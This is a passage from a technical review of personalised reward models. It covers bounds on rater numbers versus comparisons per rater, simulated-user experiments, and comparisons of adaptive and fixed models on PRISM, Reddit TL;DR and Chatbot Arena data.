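| 6,000 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.05 | 0.014 |

If the 60 raters made a million comparisons each, the bound would still round to 0.102. But 600 raters making one comparison each would lower it to 0.045 with a tenth of the original data.

Among real datasets, PRISM is near one extreme, with many raters who each provide little data, and Reddit TL;DR is near the other, with few raters who each provide a lot. With the same assumed variances, and counting each conversation as one comparison, the bound is 0.021 for the 1,287 PRISM participants in *One Adapts to Any* and 0.132 for its 40 Reddit TL;DR raters, even though Reddit TL;DR has about 19 times as much data. The true between-user variance is probably lower for Reddit TL;DR, because its raters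 had learned to agree with the researchers.

The bound is an upper limit on the difference between two losses, so none of these figures predicts a model's actual error. The real difference may be much smaller, and a model could satisfy the bound and still predict everyone's choices badly.

This bound also assumes that the model was chosen without looking at the data. Training picks whichever model fits the data best, and a good fit is partly luck. Barreto and colleagues allow for this in a second bound, which replaces g with ln(2N/δ) and roughly doubles the result. N is the number of models needed to approximate every model that training could have picked. Even if ln N were only 1,000, the limit for 60 raters would exceed 22, although the loss can't exceed 1. For a network with two billion parameters, N could be far larger. A developer can use the formulas to see what more raters or more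 comparisons would do, but not to predict how accurate a model will be.

### Many raters or many comparisons from each?

The first bound is lowest when every comparison comes from a different person. Barreto and colleagues therefore suggest sampling as many raters as there are training examples, though they acknowledge this may not be feasible.

Collecting only one comparison from each rater would defeat the purpose of an adaptive model. No two choices would share a rater ID, so the IDs would carry no information. The developer would know how often people chose each response, but not whether the people who liked brevity also liked informality. A model with separate weights for each rater could also fit any single choice by giving one weight the right sign, whatever features the model used.

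Barreto and colleagues extend their theory to new users by treating adaptation as part of the model. For each person, the model fits weights to some comparisons and then predicts others, so each rater has to supply both kinds. Suppose that fitting takes 10 comparisons and that the two variances stay the same. With a budget of 6,000 comparisons, a developer could collect 11 from each of 545 raters, for a bound of 0.047. Collecting 15 from each of 400 raters would give 0.039, which is close to the minimum. The best split still uses many raters, but each has to supply more than one comparison.

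*Metalearning with Very Few Samples Per Task* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion for a simpler problem. It proves that k + 2 examples per task are enough to learn k shared features, provided that some version of the model fits every label perfectly. If each rater counts as a task, 32 features would require 34 comparisons per rater. A number slightly above k makes sense because k weights can usually reproduce any k choices, so only further choices can expose bad features. Real raters are inconsistent, so each would probably need to supply more comparisons.

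Extra comparisons look more valuable in Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and applied to raters, their limit on the error for a new user is

(1/ν) × √((S + mU) / mn) + √(U/a)

Here S is the complexity of the shared features, U is the complexity of one user's weights, and a is the number of adaptation examples. The term ν measures how well the training raters' tastes cover the features.

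If the total number of comparisons, mn, is fixed, S/mn stays the same, while U/n, the other term under the first square root, shrinks as each rater contributes more. For a given ν, this formula therefore favours fewer raters with more comparisons each, the opposite of what the first bound suggests. An earlier result by Maurer and colleagues improved only with the number of tasks. Tripuraneni and colleagues point out that this doesn't explain why transfer learning works so well in practice, where developers often have a lot of data from only a few tasks.

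The disagreement comes from different assumptions. Barreto and colleagues treat the raters as a random sample that may be unrepresentative. Tripuraneni and colleagues assume that the raters cover the features, and any shortfall lowers ν. If the pool lacks a taste that matters to the new user, ν can fall to zero, which makes the limit infinite however many comparisons the raters make. This suggests recruiting enough people to cover the tastes that matter, then collecting enough comparisons from each to estimate their weights.

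### Experiments with different raters

When Barreto and colleagues increased the number of simulated raters from 20 to 100, their model became more accurate for 500 new users. They lengthened training in proportion, so that each rater supplied about the same number of labels in every run. Because the run with 100 raters had five times as much data as the run with 20, the experiment can't show how best to divide a fixed number of labels among raters.

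There is some evidence that the variety of raters mattered, not just the amount of data. As the pool grew, the model tended to become slightly less accurate on the training raters, because it had to fit more people at once, but its features worked better for people outside the pool.

In another experiment, the raters and the new users came from different populations. New users had a 65% chance of liking each property, while the chance for raters varied from run to run. The mismatch lowered the accuracy of both the adaptive model and the fixed one, but it hurt the fixed model much more. This is encouraging for developers whose raters aren't typical of their users. However, this kind of mismatch rarely leaves a preference entirely missing from the rater pool. If each rater had a 90% chance of liking each property, a pool of 60 would still include about six people who disliked any given one.

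A varied pool of raters helps little if training ignores which rater made each choice. In the last-layer comparison described earlier, the fixed model was trained on raters drawn from the same population as the reward-feature model's, so its training data also contained disagreement. Yet refitting it to each new user raised its accuracy only from 62.6% to 62.9%, well within the margin of error.

The design of the simulation suggests why the fixed model missed it. Most raters liked each property, so a score that roughly adds up all 13 predicts the pooled choices well. Training therefore gave the model no incentive to keep the properties separate, which it would need to do to predict the choices of a new user who likes some and dislikes others.

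### When do the raters' tastes cover the features?

The main theorem of *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) is that personalised learning is efficient when users' weights span all the directions that can change which response is best for someone.

Weights span the features if adding, subtracting and rescaling them can produce any other set of weights. Suppose there are three features and three raters:

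| Rater | Brevity | Formality | Simple vocabulary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ines | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Jonas | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Kofi | −1 | 0 | 1 |

All three raters like simple vocabulary equally, but adding Ines's weights to Kofi's and multiplying the sum by −½ gives (0, 0, −1), which describes someone who wants difficult vocabulary and doesn't care about anything else. The raters' other tastes vary enough for a model to separate vocabulary from brevity and formality. If all three gave vocabulary a weight of zero, every combination of their weights would also have a zero there, so a pool can't cover a property that all its raters ignore.

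Kang's condition is less demanding than covering every feature, because it leaves out any property that never changes a user's best response.

"Efficient" here means that the model limits regret, the reward users lose when its top-ranked response isn't their best one. In the online version, the model repeatedly serves a random user, sees which response that user chooses, and retrains. If the condition holds, total regret stays below a fixed ceiling however long this continues. In the offline version, the model learns from a fixed set of comparisons, and each tenfold cut in average regret takes a constant number of extra comparisons.

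The proofs assume that users' rewards are weighted sums of features that the model can represent, and that all parameters are bounded. They also assume that each user's best response beats every alternative by at least a fixed margin. This last assumption is hard to believe for text, since changing one word often produces a response that is nearly as good.

The theorem also covers a fixed set of known users, so it doesn't directly answer the question about new ones. Kang presents the condition as both necessary and sufficient, and states that without it total regret must grow at least logarithmically for a broad class of learning methods. But a lemma in the appendix, combined with another of the paper's theorems, implies that the assumptions already guarantee the condition, so it would never fail.

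If nobody in a fixed group cares about vocabulary, a model that misjudges vocabulary harms nobody in the group. The mistake matters only when a new user does care, and the theorem doesn't cover that case. The result of Tripuraneni and colleagues is more relevant because it concerns a new task.

Kang's online simulation had ten features and ten users, the fewest users whose weights could span that many features. Total regret accumulated early, then grew by less than 1% over the second half of the 400,000 rounds in each of three runs. In the offline simulations, with 10, 50 and 100 users, average regret fell roughly exponentially as the number of comparisons grew. All the simulated populations were diverse, so the simulations don't test what happens without diversity.

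### Recruiting raters from small groups

A developer doesn't need a training rater who resembles each future user. A primary-school teacher who prefers simple wording could supply the feature that the English learner needs. Recruiting members of a small demographic group improves the features only if those people have preferences that the rest of the pool lacks. Kang likewise distinguishes generic demographic variety from variety in users' weights.

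A small random pool of raters is likely to include very few people with a rare taste, and may include none. If 2% of a population cares about some property, a random pool of 60 raters will include just over one such person on average, and a pool of 600 will include about 12.

One rater like the new user may not be enough, because the model has a limited number of features and training favours those that lower the average loss most. Suppose a vocabulary feature would cut one rater's loss from 0.69 to 0.10. Averaged over 60 raters, that is a reduction of about 0.01, so training would favour a feature that cut everyone's loss by 0.02. If 12 of the 60 raters cared about vocabulary, the vocabulary feature would cut the average loss by about 0.12.

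Developers can deliberately recruit a larger share of raters with uncommon tastes than exists in the population. In a fixed model, this shifts the scores that all users share. In an adaptive model, each rater has separate weights, so the extra raters mainly affect which features the model learns. They can still affect other users' scores if the method also learns its starting weights from the pool of raters, as Meta Reward Modeling does.

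The model may still miss some tastes. A developer can look for users whose choices the model predicts only about half the time, even after many comparisons. Some of these users will be inconsistent, which the developer can check by repeating a few comparisons. If someone gives the same answers the second time, the model may well lack a feature that this person cares about. The developer should then recruit more raters with similar tastes and retrain the model.

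## Do adapted models beat fixed ones when the raters are simulated?

Adaptive reward models usually beat fixed ones by a wide margin when simulated raters disagree a lot, but perform about the same when the raters mostly agree. Researchers set the level of disagreement, so the size of the margin depends partly on how they design the test.

### A simulation with 13 measurable properties

Barreto and colleagues' main experiment is the simulation described earlier, in which users like or dislike 13 measurable properties of UltraFeedback's responses. Some are surface features, such as length or the share of characters that are vowels. Others depend on grammar, such as the share of words that are adverbs, and a few depend on meaning, such as the share of words that are synonyms of a word in the prompt.

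The researchers put each property on a scale from 0 to 1 and subtracted the median, so a typical response scores about zero. A like counts as +1 and a dislike as −1, and the user chooses the response with the higher total. Suppose response A scores 0.3 higher than response B on length and 0.1 higher on adverbs, and the two are otherwise equal. A user who likes long responses and dislikes adverbs gives A a lead of 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so that user always chooses A.

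Both the fixed and the adaptive model started from Gemma 1.1, a Google language model with two billion parameters. Training went through UltraFeedback about three times, and the researchers randomly assigned each comparison to one of 60 raters every time it came up. They then drew 500 new users, fitted weights for each, and tested those weights on about 100 other comparisons per user. They ran the whole experiment five times.

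One setting, p, controls how much the users agree. It is the chance that a user likes any given property. At p = 0.5, every user has an equally likely opposite, so half the population prefers each response and no fixed model can beat 50% on average. At p = 1 all users are identical, and adaptation has nothing to add. A rough calculation fills in the values between. If the 13 properties varied independently, to the same degree and along a bell curve, a user who likes k of them would agree with the majority with probability

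1/2 + arcsin((2k − 13) / 13) / π

Averaging this over all users gives the highest accuracy that a fixed model could reach:

| Chance of liking each property (p) | Chance that two users differ on a property | Best possible fixed model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 48% | 57% |
| 70% | 42% | 64% |
| 80% | 32% | 72% |
| 90% | 18% | 83% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% |

Most of the experiments used p = 0.7. The fixed model's accuracy for new users was 62.6%, close to the 64% in the table, so it had probably learned nearly everything a fixed model could. The reward-feature model reached 70.5% with 10 adaptation examples and 76.6% with 30, though the result with 30 varied a lot between runs. These simulated users never contradict themselves, so a perfect adaptive model would score 100%. The remaining errors came from imperfect features or too few examples.

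In an earlier version of the work, Barreto and colleagues changed the level of agreement more drastically. They used GPT-4's four ratings of each UltraFeedback response, such as helpfulness and honesty, and tested the same three new users with two pools of raters. In one pool, most raters cared mainly about a single rating. The four ratings tend to rise and fall together, so four users who each cared about only one of them would all agree on 54% of comparisons, and at least three would agree on 85%. Adaptation did little for two of the new users, whose choices matched the majority vote about 70% of the time, but it clearly helped the third, who disliked one of the four qualities.

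The raters in the other pool had opposing tastes. The fixed model's accuracy fell to chance because their choices cancelled out, while the reward-feature model did roughly as well as before. When the researchers replaced the four ratings with simple measures, such as length and the number of adjectives, the reward-feature model's accuracy rose to 80–90%. The benefit of adaptation therefore depends on how easily the model can learn the features, as well as on how much people disagree.

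### Two language models from 2024

In the 13-property simulation, the version with a small neural network adapted but still did worse than a fixed model. Giving the network five hidden layers instead of three reduced its accuracy with 10 examples further, to 52.4%.

Barreto and colleagues also showed 10 of a user's comparisons to two leading language models of 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, and had them judge a new pair. They had each model judge every pair in both orders to cancel out any bias towards the response shown first. Both models performed close to chance.

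The researchers suspected that the models had ignored the examples and applied their own standards, which had little to do with vowels or adverbs. They checked this with a user who cared only about GPT-4's helpfulness ratings. Gemini was right 62.0% of the time with 10 examples and 63.4% with none, and GPT-4o was right 63.9% with 10. The models' own standards were now useful, but the examples still made no real difference.

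The prompt may partly explain the poor result. It instructed the model to act as an impartial judge of quality and to be "as objective as possible", and it presented the examples only as help in understanding the task. It included no statement that one person had made all the choices, and no instruction to predict what that person would prefer. A model that followed this prompt closely would have ignored the user's tastes.

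### Newer language models

Tests of newer models on related tasks give mixed results. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), GPT-5.2 read an assistant's stored memories about a user and predicted which of two responses the user preferred. It was right 55.5% of the time when the responses were written by GPT-5.2 and 58.8% of the time when they were written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Always giving the most common answer would have been right 70.6% of the time on the Gemini responses.

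*Test-Time Personalization* (2026) compared a reward model trained for each user with a language model, Qwen3-4B, that had a description of the user in its prompt. The language model was right 49.9% of the time, and the reward model did clearly better at choosing among 30 candidate texts. But Qwen3-4B is small, and the paper counted whichever text shared more wording with a reference text as the "preferred" one.

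*CUPID* (2025) tested whether models could infer a user's preferences from earlier conversations. No model scored above 60% on F1, which combines the share of inferred preferences that were right with the share of real preferences that the model found. Scores rose by about 20 to 30 points when the researchers supplied only the relevant conversations, so much of the difficulty seems to be in finding those conversations.

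Other results are more encouraging. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) found that language models can generally uncover a user's hidden preferences through conversation, although success varied widely between tasks. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed language models between one and eight past judgements from each of 32 trained human annotators. This raised accuracy by up to 9.9 percentage points over the same model without examples, with the largest gains when the examples included the annotator's own explanation of each choice. Even these models, which dated from 2024 and 2025, could learn something about a person from a few examples.

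None of these studies showed a leading 2026 model 10 choices made by one of the 13-property users, so it's unclear whether such a model would beat the reward-feature model. A model that can run code could in principle count the vowels and adverbs and fit the weights itself.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful check on this kind of test. A language model wrote one response to meet a particular user's criteria and another to avoid them. Without any information about the user, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash picked the response that met the criteria 65% to 76% of the time, depending on the model and the subject.

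Some apparent personal taste in this benchmark is therefore predictable without knowing the person. Ma and colleagues suggest that personal criteria overlap with general standards of quality. Their human ratings support this, because responses that avoided the user's criteria also scored lower on helpfulness, at 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5 compared with 4.9 to 5.0. Gemini 3 Flash, with no user information, also beat all four trained personalised methods. Those methods used a much older and smaller language model, and had little to adapt to because the benchmark has only one question per user. Still, a better base model can make more difference than adaptation, so a fair comparison would use the same base model for the adapted and fixed versions.

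### Public reward models as users

Barreto and colleagues wrote the users' tastes themselves in the 13-property simulation. They also ran a test without hand-written tastes, using eight public reward models as the users. Whichever response a reward model scored higher counted as its choice. The researchers trained on the choices of seven reward models and adapted to the eighth, then repeated this until each one had been the new user.

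These reward models often agree because their developers trained them on pooled human preferences. The researchers therefore removed every comparison on which two or fewer of the eight models disagreed with the majority. That left 23,614 of 60,829 training comparisons and 401 of 985 test comparisons, about 40% of each set.

The filter made the test much harder for a fixed model. Every remaining comparison split the eight reward models 5–3 or 4–4, so even a fixed model that always matched the majority would average at most 62.5% accuracy across the eight. On the comparisons the researchers removed, the same model would average at least 75%.

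With enough adaptation examples, the reward-feature model matched or significantly beat the fixed model, depending on which reward model simulated the new user. This is better evidence that the method can discover features on its own than the 13-property simulation was. But the test covered only the comparisons on which users disagree most. If adaptation gained 10 points on those and nothing on the rest, the gain across the full dataset would be about 4 points.

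Barreto's team also compared their reward-feature model with variational preference learning, the encoder method of Poddar and colleagues. The two tied, with 61.6% for the reward-feature model and 61.5% for the encoder. The comparison followed Poddar and colleagues' set-up, in which each of four simulated raters judges responses by one of UltraFeedback's four ratings and the model adapts to a rater from two to eight comparisons. The same four raters appear in training and testing, so the tie doesn't show which method would do better with new users. The procedures also differed slightly, in that Poddar and colleagues drew new adaptation examples for every test comparison, while Barreto's team fitted each set of weights once and used it for the whole test.

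### Eight methods on PersonalLLM and P-SOUPS

Dong and colleagues compared eight methods on the same data, mostly using Llama 2, a 2023 language model with seven billion parameters. The table gives each method's accuracy with the largest training sets, which had 100,000 comparisons for PersonalLLM and 50,000 for P-SOUPS.

| Method | PersonalLLM | P-SOUPS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existing reward model, no further training | 62% | 51% |
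| Fixed reward model trained on pooled choices | 74% | 49% |
| Language model shown three of the user's past choices | 51% | 48% |
| One reward model with the user's ID in the prompt | 72% | 50% |
| Variational preference learning | 74% | 62% |
| Group Preference Optimization | 81% | 51% |
| A separate reward model for each user | 86% | 80% |
| One reward model with a learned vector for each user | 88% | 86% |

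On P-SOUPS, where the simulated users have opposite tastes by design, the best method beat the fixed model by about 37 percentage points. The researchers themselves report differences between methods of up to 36 points. On PersonalLLM, the gap was 14 points. The larger gap on P-SOUPS makes sense because its users disagree more often. At least 30% of users dissent from the majority on 98% of P-SOUPS comparisons, but on only 16% of PersonalLLM comparisons.

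Adding a user ID to the prompt gave about the same accuracy as the fixed model. The most accurate method learns a vector for each user. During training, it predicts each choice twice, once with that user's vector and once with a generic one. This lets it learn both what users have in common and how they differ, which may be why it beat separate reward models that were each trained on only one person's data.

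All the users in the table also appeared in the training data, and the training sets were far larger than a new user would supply. In a separate test on new PersonalLLM users, Group Preference Optimization reached 83% with 30 comparisons from each user, compared with 74% for the fixed model. Adaptation can therefore beat a fixed model with little data from each user, at least for simulated users like these.

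### Room for personalisation

To predict when personalisation will be worthwhile, Dong and colleagues propose measuring the room for it:

room = consistency of the users − accuracy of a fixed reward model

Accuracy can't exceed the users' own consistency, because no model can predict choices that a person makes at random. Personalisation could therefore add at most the difference between that consistency and the fixed model's accuracy.

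Simulated users are perfectly consistent, so the most a model could gain is 100 − 49 = 51 points on P-SOUPS and 100 − 74 = 26 on PersonalLLM. The best methods gained 37 and 14 points, roughly 70% and 50% of the maximum. In the 13-property simulation with p = 0.7, the maximum gain is about 37 points, and the reward-feature model gained 8 with 10 examples and 14 with 30.

The measure is harder to apply to real people, because asking someone the same question twice doesn't directly give the upper limit on a model's accuracy. Someone who picks their preferred response 90% of the time will make the same choice twice only 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a model that knew their preferences perfectly would be right 90% of the time. Using the repeat rate as the limit would therefore underestimate the room for improvement by 8 percentage points.

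Dong and colleagues found that, across P-SOUPS, PersonalLLM and Reddit TL;DR, the gains from personalisation were larger where a fixed model left more room for improvement. But this comparison covers only three datasets, and part of the relationship is automatic, because a fixed model that does badly leaves more room by definition and is also easier for another method to improve on.

### What the simulations build in

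The simulated raters are perfectly consistent, which makes the gains look larger than they would be with real people. If users picked the response they preferred only 90% of the time, a model that identified their real preference with accuracy a would match 0.9a + 0.1(1 − a) of their choices. In the 13-property simulation with 30 examples, the adapted model's score would fall from 76.6% to 71.3% and the fixed model's from 62.6% to 60.1%, so the gap would shrink from 14 points to about 11. It would probably shrink further, because about three of each user's 30 adaptation examples would record the wrong preference.

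The form of the simulated preferences also favours some methods. Each 13-property user scores an answer by adding up 13 numbers, and the reward-feature model adds up weighted features, so the method's main assumption is true by construction. PersonalLLM is similar. Its users are weighted averages of ten reward models, so a model whose features reproduced those ten scores could represent every user exactly. A simulated user who likes length likes it for every prompt and without limit, whereas real people may want long answers to some questions and short ones to others, or care about a property only up to a point.

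Language models can simulate users whose preferences don't come from a formula. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), they act as students with hidden profiles who choose between answers in six teaching styles. But users simulated this way may be too alike. Zollo and colleagues gave a reward model 1,000 written personas and had it score eight responses to each prompt for each persona. On close to 90% of prompts, a majority of personas favored the same response. With PersonalLLM's weighted mixtures, a majority of simulated users agreed on only about half of the prompts.

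Researchers also choose how much the simulated users disagree. In the 13-property simulation they set p, in the test with public reward models they filtered out cases of agreement, and in P-SOUPS they gave users opposite goals. In PersonalLLM, a setting controls how evenly each user's weight is spread over the ten reward models. Uneven weights produce users who each resemble one reward model, while even weights make all users similar. These choices aren't wrong, but because of them a margin of 14 or 37 points can't be used to estimate how much real users would benefit.

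### The case for simulated tests

Zollo and colleagues defend PersonalLLM by comparing it to ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that was central to progress in computer vision. They argue that methods that got better at ImageNet also got better at real applications, even though telling 120 breeds of dog apart isn't a realistic task. They also asked their simulated users opinion-poll questions. The answers scored 0.839 out of 1 for similarity to the US population's, higher than those of any language model in the study by Santurkar and colleagues. This shows that the simulated population has a realistic mix of opinions, but the individuals in it could still be unrealistic.

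The comparison with ImageNet is limited because PersonalLLM's preferences are simulated, whereas ImageNet's photographs were real. A stronger argument for simulation is that it lets researchers change one thing at a time. When Barreto's team switched to raters with opposing tastes, the prompts, responses and new users all stayed the same, so the fixed model's fall to chance must have come from the raters' disagreement. A more divided group of real people would probably also ask different questions and differ in how consistently they rated responses, which would make the cause much harder to identify. Dong and colleagues defend their use of synthetic data similarly, saying that controlled datasets show how the properties of the data affect each method.

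Simulated tests are less reliable for choosing between methods. Group Preference Optimization beat the fixed model by 7 points on PersonalLLM but only 2 on P-SOUPS. Variational preference learning tied with the fixed model on PersonalLLM and beat it by 13 points on P-SOUPS. A developer who tested on only one of these datasets could easily pick the worse method for the other.

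## Do adapted models beat fixed ones when the raters are real people?

In the real raters' data from PRISM and Reddit TL;DR, most adaptive methods score about the same as, or worse than, a fixed reward model trained on the same people's pooled choices. The best ones usually gain one or two percentage points, far less than they gain with simulated users. One method gained more on comparisons that researchers had selected because personal taste seemed to matter.

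### The same methods in four studies

Four teams have re-run methods from earlier sections, covering LoRe, PAL and variational preference learning (VPL). Three of the teams were also testing their own new methods. The fourth team's paper, *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025), mainly compares existing methods. The table shows pairwise accuracy in percent.

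| Study and dataset | Fixed | VPL | PAL | LoRe | Study's own method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *One Adapts to Any*, PRISM | 64.2 | 64.0 | 61.4 | 63.1 | 65.2 |
| Lee and colleagues, PRISM | 60.2 | 58.8 | 60.8 | 59.7 | 61.6 |
| Rezk and colleagues, PRISM | 64.5 | 60.3 | 62.5 | 60.3 | – |
| Zhang, Lin and colleagues, filtered PRISM | 63.3 | 58.3 | 56.7 | – | 65.3 |
| *One Adapts to Any*, Reddit TL;DR | 67.8 | 67.7 | 65.9 | 68.6 | 69.6 |
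| Lee and colleagues, Reddit TL;DR | 60.4 | 56.7 | 60.6 | 61.0 | 62.4 |
| Rezk and colleagues, Reddit TL;DR | 73.7 | 68.7 | 87.0 | 82.6 | – |
| Zhang, Lin and colleagues, filtered Chatbot Arena | 67.2 | 58.1 | 57.3 | – | 72.7 |

VPL scored below the fixed model in all eight rows, although the difference was negligible in two. LoRe scored below the fixed model on PRISM in all three studies that tried it there, and above it on Reddit TL;DR in all three.

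Every team that proposed a method found that it beat the fixed model. This is unsurprising because a method that lost would be hard to publish, and researchers probably tune their own method more carefully than the baselines. The one team without a method to promote found that the fixed model beat every adaptive method on PRISM.

LoRe's published PRISM results are hard to rely on. Rezk and colleagues report that the released code doesn't reproduce them because of a problem in how the data were prepared. PReF's published PRISM results don't show how well it predicts real people's choices, because language models supplied the choices. When Rezk and colleagues trained a modified PReF on the participants' real choices, it scored 62.7%, compared with 64.5% for the fixed model.

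### Small gains on PRISM and Reddit TL;DR

*One Adapts to Any* used half of each new PRISM user's data for adaptation and half for testing, and adapted to each new Reddit TL;DR user with 50 examples. Group Preference Optimization and a fine-tuned version of SynthesizeMe, the method that writes personas, scored within 0.3 percentage points of the fixed model on both datasets. Only Meta Reward Modeling, the paper's own method, clearly beat the fixed model on both, by 1.0 points on PRISM and 1.8 on Reddit TL;DR.

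Some of that lead comes from a better base model. Most methods in the comparison, including the fixed model, used text representations from the first version of Skywork-Reward, an open reward model. Meta Reward Modeling got its best scores with the second version. With the first version, it scored 64.9% on PRISM and 69.0% on Reddit TL;DR, which reduces its lead to 0.7 and 1.2 points, respectively.

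The paper reports that its best scores beat the strongest competing method by a statistically significant margin over 20 random splits. But all 20 splits draw on the same people, only 40 in the case of Reddit TL;DR, so the gain could disappear with a different group of raters.

Lee and colleagues started from a much smaller language model, with 0.6 billion parameters, and all their scores are lower. Their method, variational reward factorization, beat the fixed model by 1.4 points on PRISM and 2.0 on Reddit TL;DR. Two teams with different methods and base models found gains of about the same size, so the gains are more likely to be real.

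Pairwise accuracy may also miss part of the benefit. Lee and colleagues checked whether the predicted probabilities were realistic, meaning that predictions made with 80% confidence come true about 80% of the time. On PRISM, the average mismatch fell from 8.4 percentage points for the fixed model to 2.7 for their adaptive model. The fixed model ranked about 60% of the pairs correctly, but it was too confident when it was wrong, so its average loss was 0.686, hardly better than the 0.693 it would have got by answering 50% every time. The adaptive model's loss was 0.635.

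Better probabilities matter for reinforcement learning, which uses the size of the gap between scores as well as its direction. However, it isn't clear that adaptation caused the improvement. The method's loss function is designed to shrink uncertain gaps, and a developer might get a similar improvement by shrinking a fixed model's scores. On Reddit TL;DR, the mismatch fell when each training rater supplied 100 comparisons but rose slightly when each supplied 150.

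### Two surprising results

In their main results, Rezk and colleagues report a much higher score for the fixed model on PRISM, 77.9%, compared with 52.8% to 74.3% for the adaptive methods. These figures come from one test comparison for each of 139 new users, because another measurement in the same experiment took a lot of computation. With so few comparisons, chance alone can easily shift a score by seven or eight points.

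On the full test set, which the table above uses, the fixed model scored 64.5% and the adaptive methods scored between 49.1% and 62.7%. Every method scored 3 to 13 points higher on the small set, so its 139 comparisons were probably easier than usual. The fixed model scored highest on both sets, but on the full set it led the best adaptive method by only 1.8 points.

The same team's Reddit TL;DR results are the most favourable to adaptation in the table. PAL beat the fixed model by 13 points and LoRe beat it by 9. Yet PAL did about 21 points better in this experiment than in *One Adapts to Any*, even though the reward models here had fewer than 200 million parameters and that paper used representations from a model with eight billion.

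More data could explain some of this. Rezk and colleagues trained on about 2,100 comparisons from each of ten raters, about ten times the total in *One Adapts to Any*'s 100-comparison setting. But Dong and colleagues also had plenty of data, from the five busiest Reddit TL;DR raters, and found that nearly all methods performed about equally well. The only exception, a language model given a few of the rater's past choices in its prompt, did little better than chance.

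Rezk and colleagues call their Reddit TL;DR data "binary stylistic preferences", which is odd because the original labels record which summary a person thought was better overall. If the labels in their experiment instead follow a simple rule, such as some users preferring long summaries and others short ones, it should be grouped with the simulations. Until that is clear, the 13-point gain is weak evidence about real people.

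### Comparisons chosen for personal taste

Chatbot Arena is a website where people chat with two anonymous language models and choose the better response. SynthesizeMe filters data from Chatbot Arena and PRISM to find difficult comparisons where personalisation could make a difference. The filtered data covers 131 Chatbot Arena users and 720 PRISM participants.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested P-GenRM, the reward model that writes new criteria for each request, on this data. It beat a fixed model of the same size (eight billion parameters) by 5.5 points on Chatbot Arena and 2.1 on PRISM. Averaging the scores from 24 sets of criteria widened the leads to 8.7 and 4.8 points. These are the largest gains over a well-trained fixed model in any of these tests with real people's choices.

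At 70 billion parameters, P-GenRM's lead on Chatbot Arena shrank to 2.3 points, about the size of the statistical uncertainty, because the fixed model had improved by 3.9 points and P-GenRM by only 0.7. So on Chatbot Arena, using a larger fixed model achieved much of the gain that came from adapting the smaller one. On PRISM, however, the larger fixed model was no better than the smaller one (63.4% and 63.3%), and P-GenRM's lead grew slightly, to 2.8 points.

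It is also unclear how much of P-GenRM's advantage comes from the user's past choices. P-GenRM learned to reason in writing from a stronger language model's examples, whereas the fixed model only outputs a number. A fairer comparison would include a model with the same training and written reasoning but no access to the user's past choices.

There is some indirect evidence that a person's past choices matter. When P-GenRM used eight similar users in place of the person's own history, its accuracy on Chatbot Arena fell from 72.7% to 66.9%, about the same as the fixed model's. But other people's choices can mislead the model, so the drop may overstate how much the person's own choices contribute.

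How much SynthesizeMe helps depends heavily on what it is compared with. In tests by Zhang, Lin and colleagues, a language model judging responses with no training and no information about the user was right 56.4% of the time on Chatbot Arena and 52.0% on PRISM. Adding a SynthesizeMe persona raised this to 61.1% and 54.7%. When they combined SynthesizeMe with a trained reward model, it scored 2.6 points higher than the fixed model on Chatbot Arena and 0.4 points lower on PRISM, with both differences within the margin of error. According to *One Adapts to Any*, SynthesizeMe's developers had found that personalisation fails when each person supplies little feedback.

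### Personalized RewardBench

Personalized RewardBench uses real people's questions, but not their choices between responses. The questions come from a question-and-answer website, and language models extracted criteria from each person's explanation of what they wanted. A language model wrote the responses, and Ma and colleagues counted the one that met the person's criteria as preferred.

They trained five kinds of reward model on Chatbot Arena data and tested them on these pairs. Because each person has only one question in the benchmark, the models couldn't adapt to that person's comparisons. Some versions instead received a profile based on the person's earlier posts.

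Whether adapted models beat the fixed one depended on the base model. With a three-billion-parameter version of Llama, the fixed model averaged 70.4% across the three subject areas and beat every adaptive method, with or without a profile. With an eight-billion-parameter version, the fixed model averaged 59.2%, while VPL with a profile reached 66.6%. A developer who tested only the larger version would see a large gain from adaptation but miss that the smaller fixed model did better than anything built on the larger one.

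Even the effect of the profile changed direction. Adding it to the fixed model raised accuracy by 1.9 points on the larger base model and lowered it by 1.9 on the smaller one. (The appendix also describes the version without a profile as receiving some context about the user, so it may not have been a completely fixed model.)

### Why scores from different studies can't be compared

Excluding the 139-comparison test, the fixed models that these studies trained on PRISM scored between 59.2% and 64.5% on it. When scoring each response once, no adaptive method led a fixed model on PRISM by as much as this 5.3-point gap. A method that scores 65% in one study therefore hasn't beaten a fixed model that scores 62% in another. Only comparisons within a study, using the same test data and base model, are informative.

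Whether adaptive methods beat a fixed model can depend on how strong the fixed model is, even within one study. Rezk and colleagues trained two fixed models on PRISM. One scored a text using the language model's representation of the last token (a word or part of a word) and was right 64.5% of the time. The other averaged scores over all the tokens and was right 59.2% of the time. Every adaptive method lost to the first model, but VPL, PAL, PReF and one of two versions of LoRe would have beaten the second.

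Comparing an adaptive model with an off-the-shelf reward model is even more misleading. In *One Adapts to Any*, the original Skywork-Reward model scored 59.5% for new PRISM users. Training a fixed model on other participants' choices raised this to 64.2%, and adapting to each person raised it to at most 65.2%. Adaptation seems to gain 5.7 points over the off-the-shelf model, but 4.7 of them come from learning what PRISM participants like on average. On Reddit TL;DR, 5.2 of the 7.0 points come from training the fixed model.

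The studies also build their pairs differently. Researchers using PRISM have to decide which ratings to turn into comparisons. The filtered version leaves out pairs whose ratings were less than 10% apart, which should raise every method's accuracy because people's choices between nearly equal responses are hard to predict. Selecting comparisons where personal taste seems to matter should lower a fixed model's accuracy.

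Finally, the studies differ in how much data they have on each person and in their pools of raters. P-GenRM used three past comparisons from each person. *One Adapts to Any* used 50 adaptation examples from each new Reddit TL;DR user, while Rezk and colleagues had about 100 comparisons from each new user for adaptation and testing together. Dong and colleagues used five Reddit TL;DR raters, all in the training data, whereas the other studies used about 40 raters and held some out as new users.

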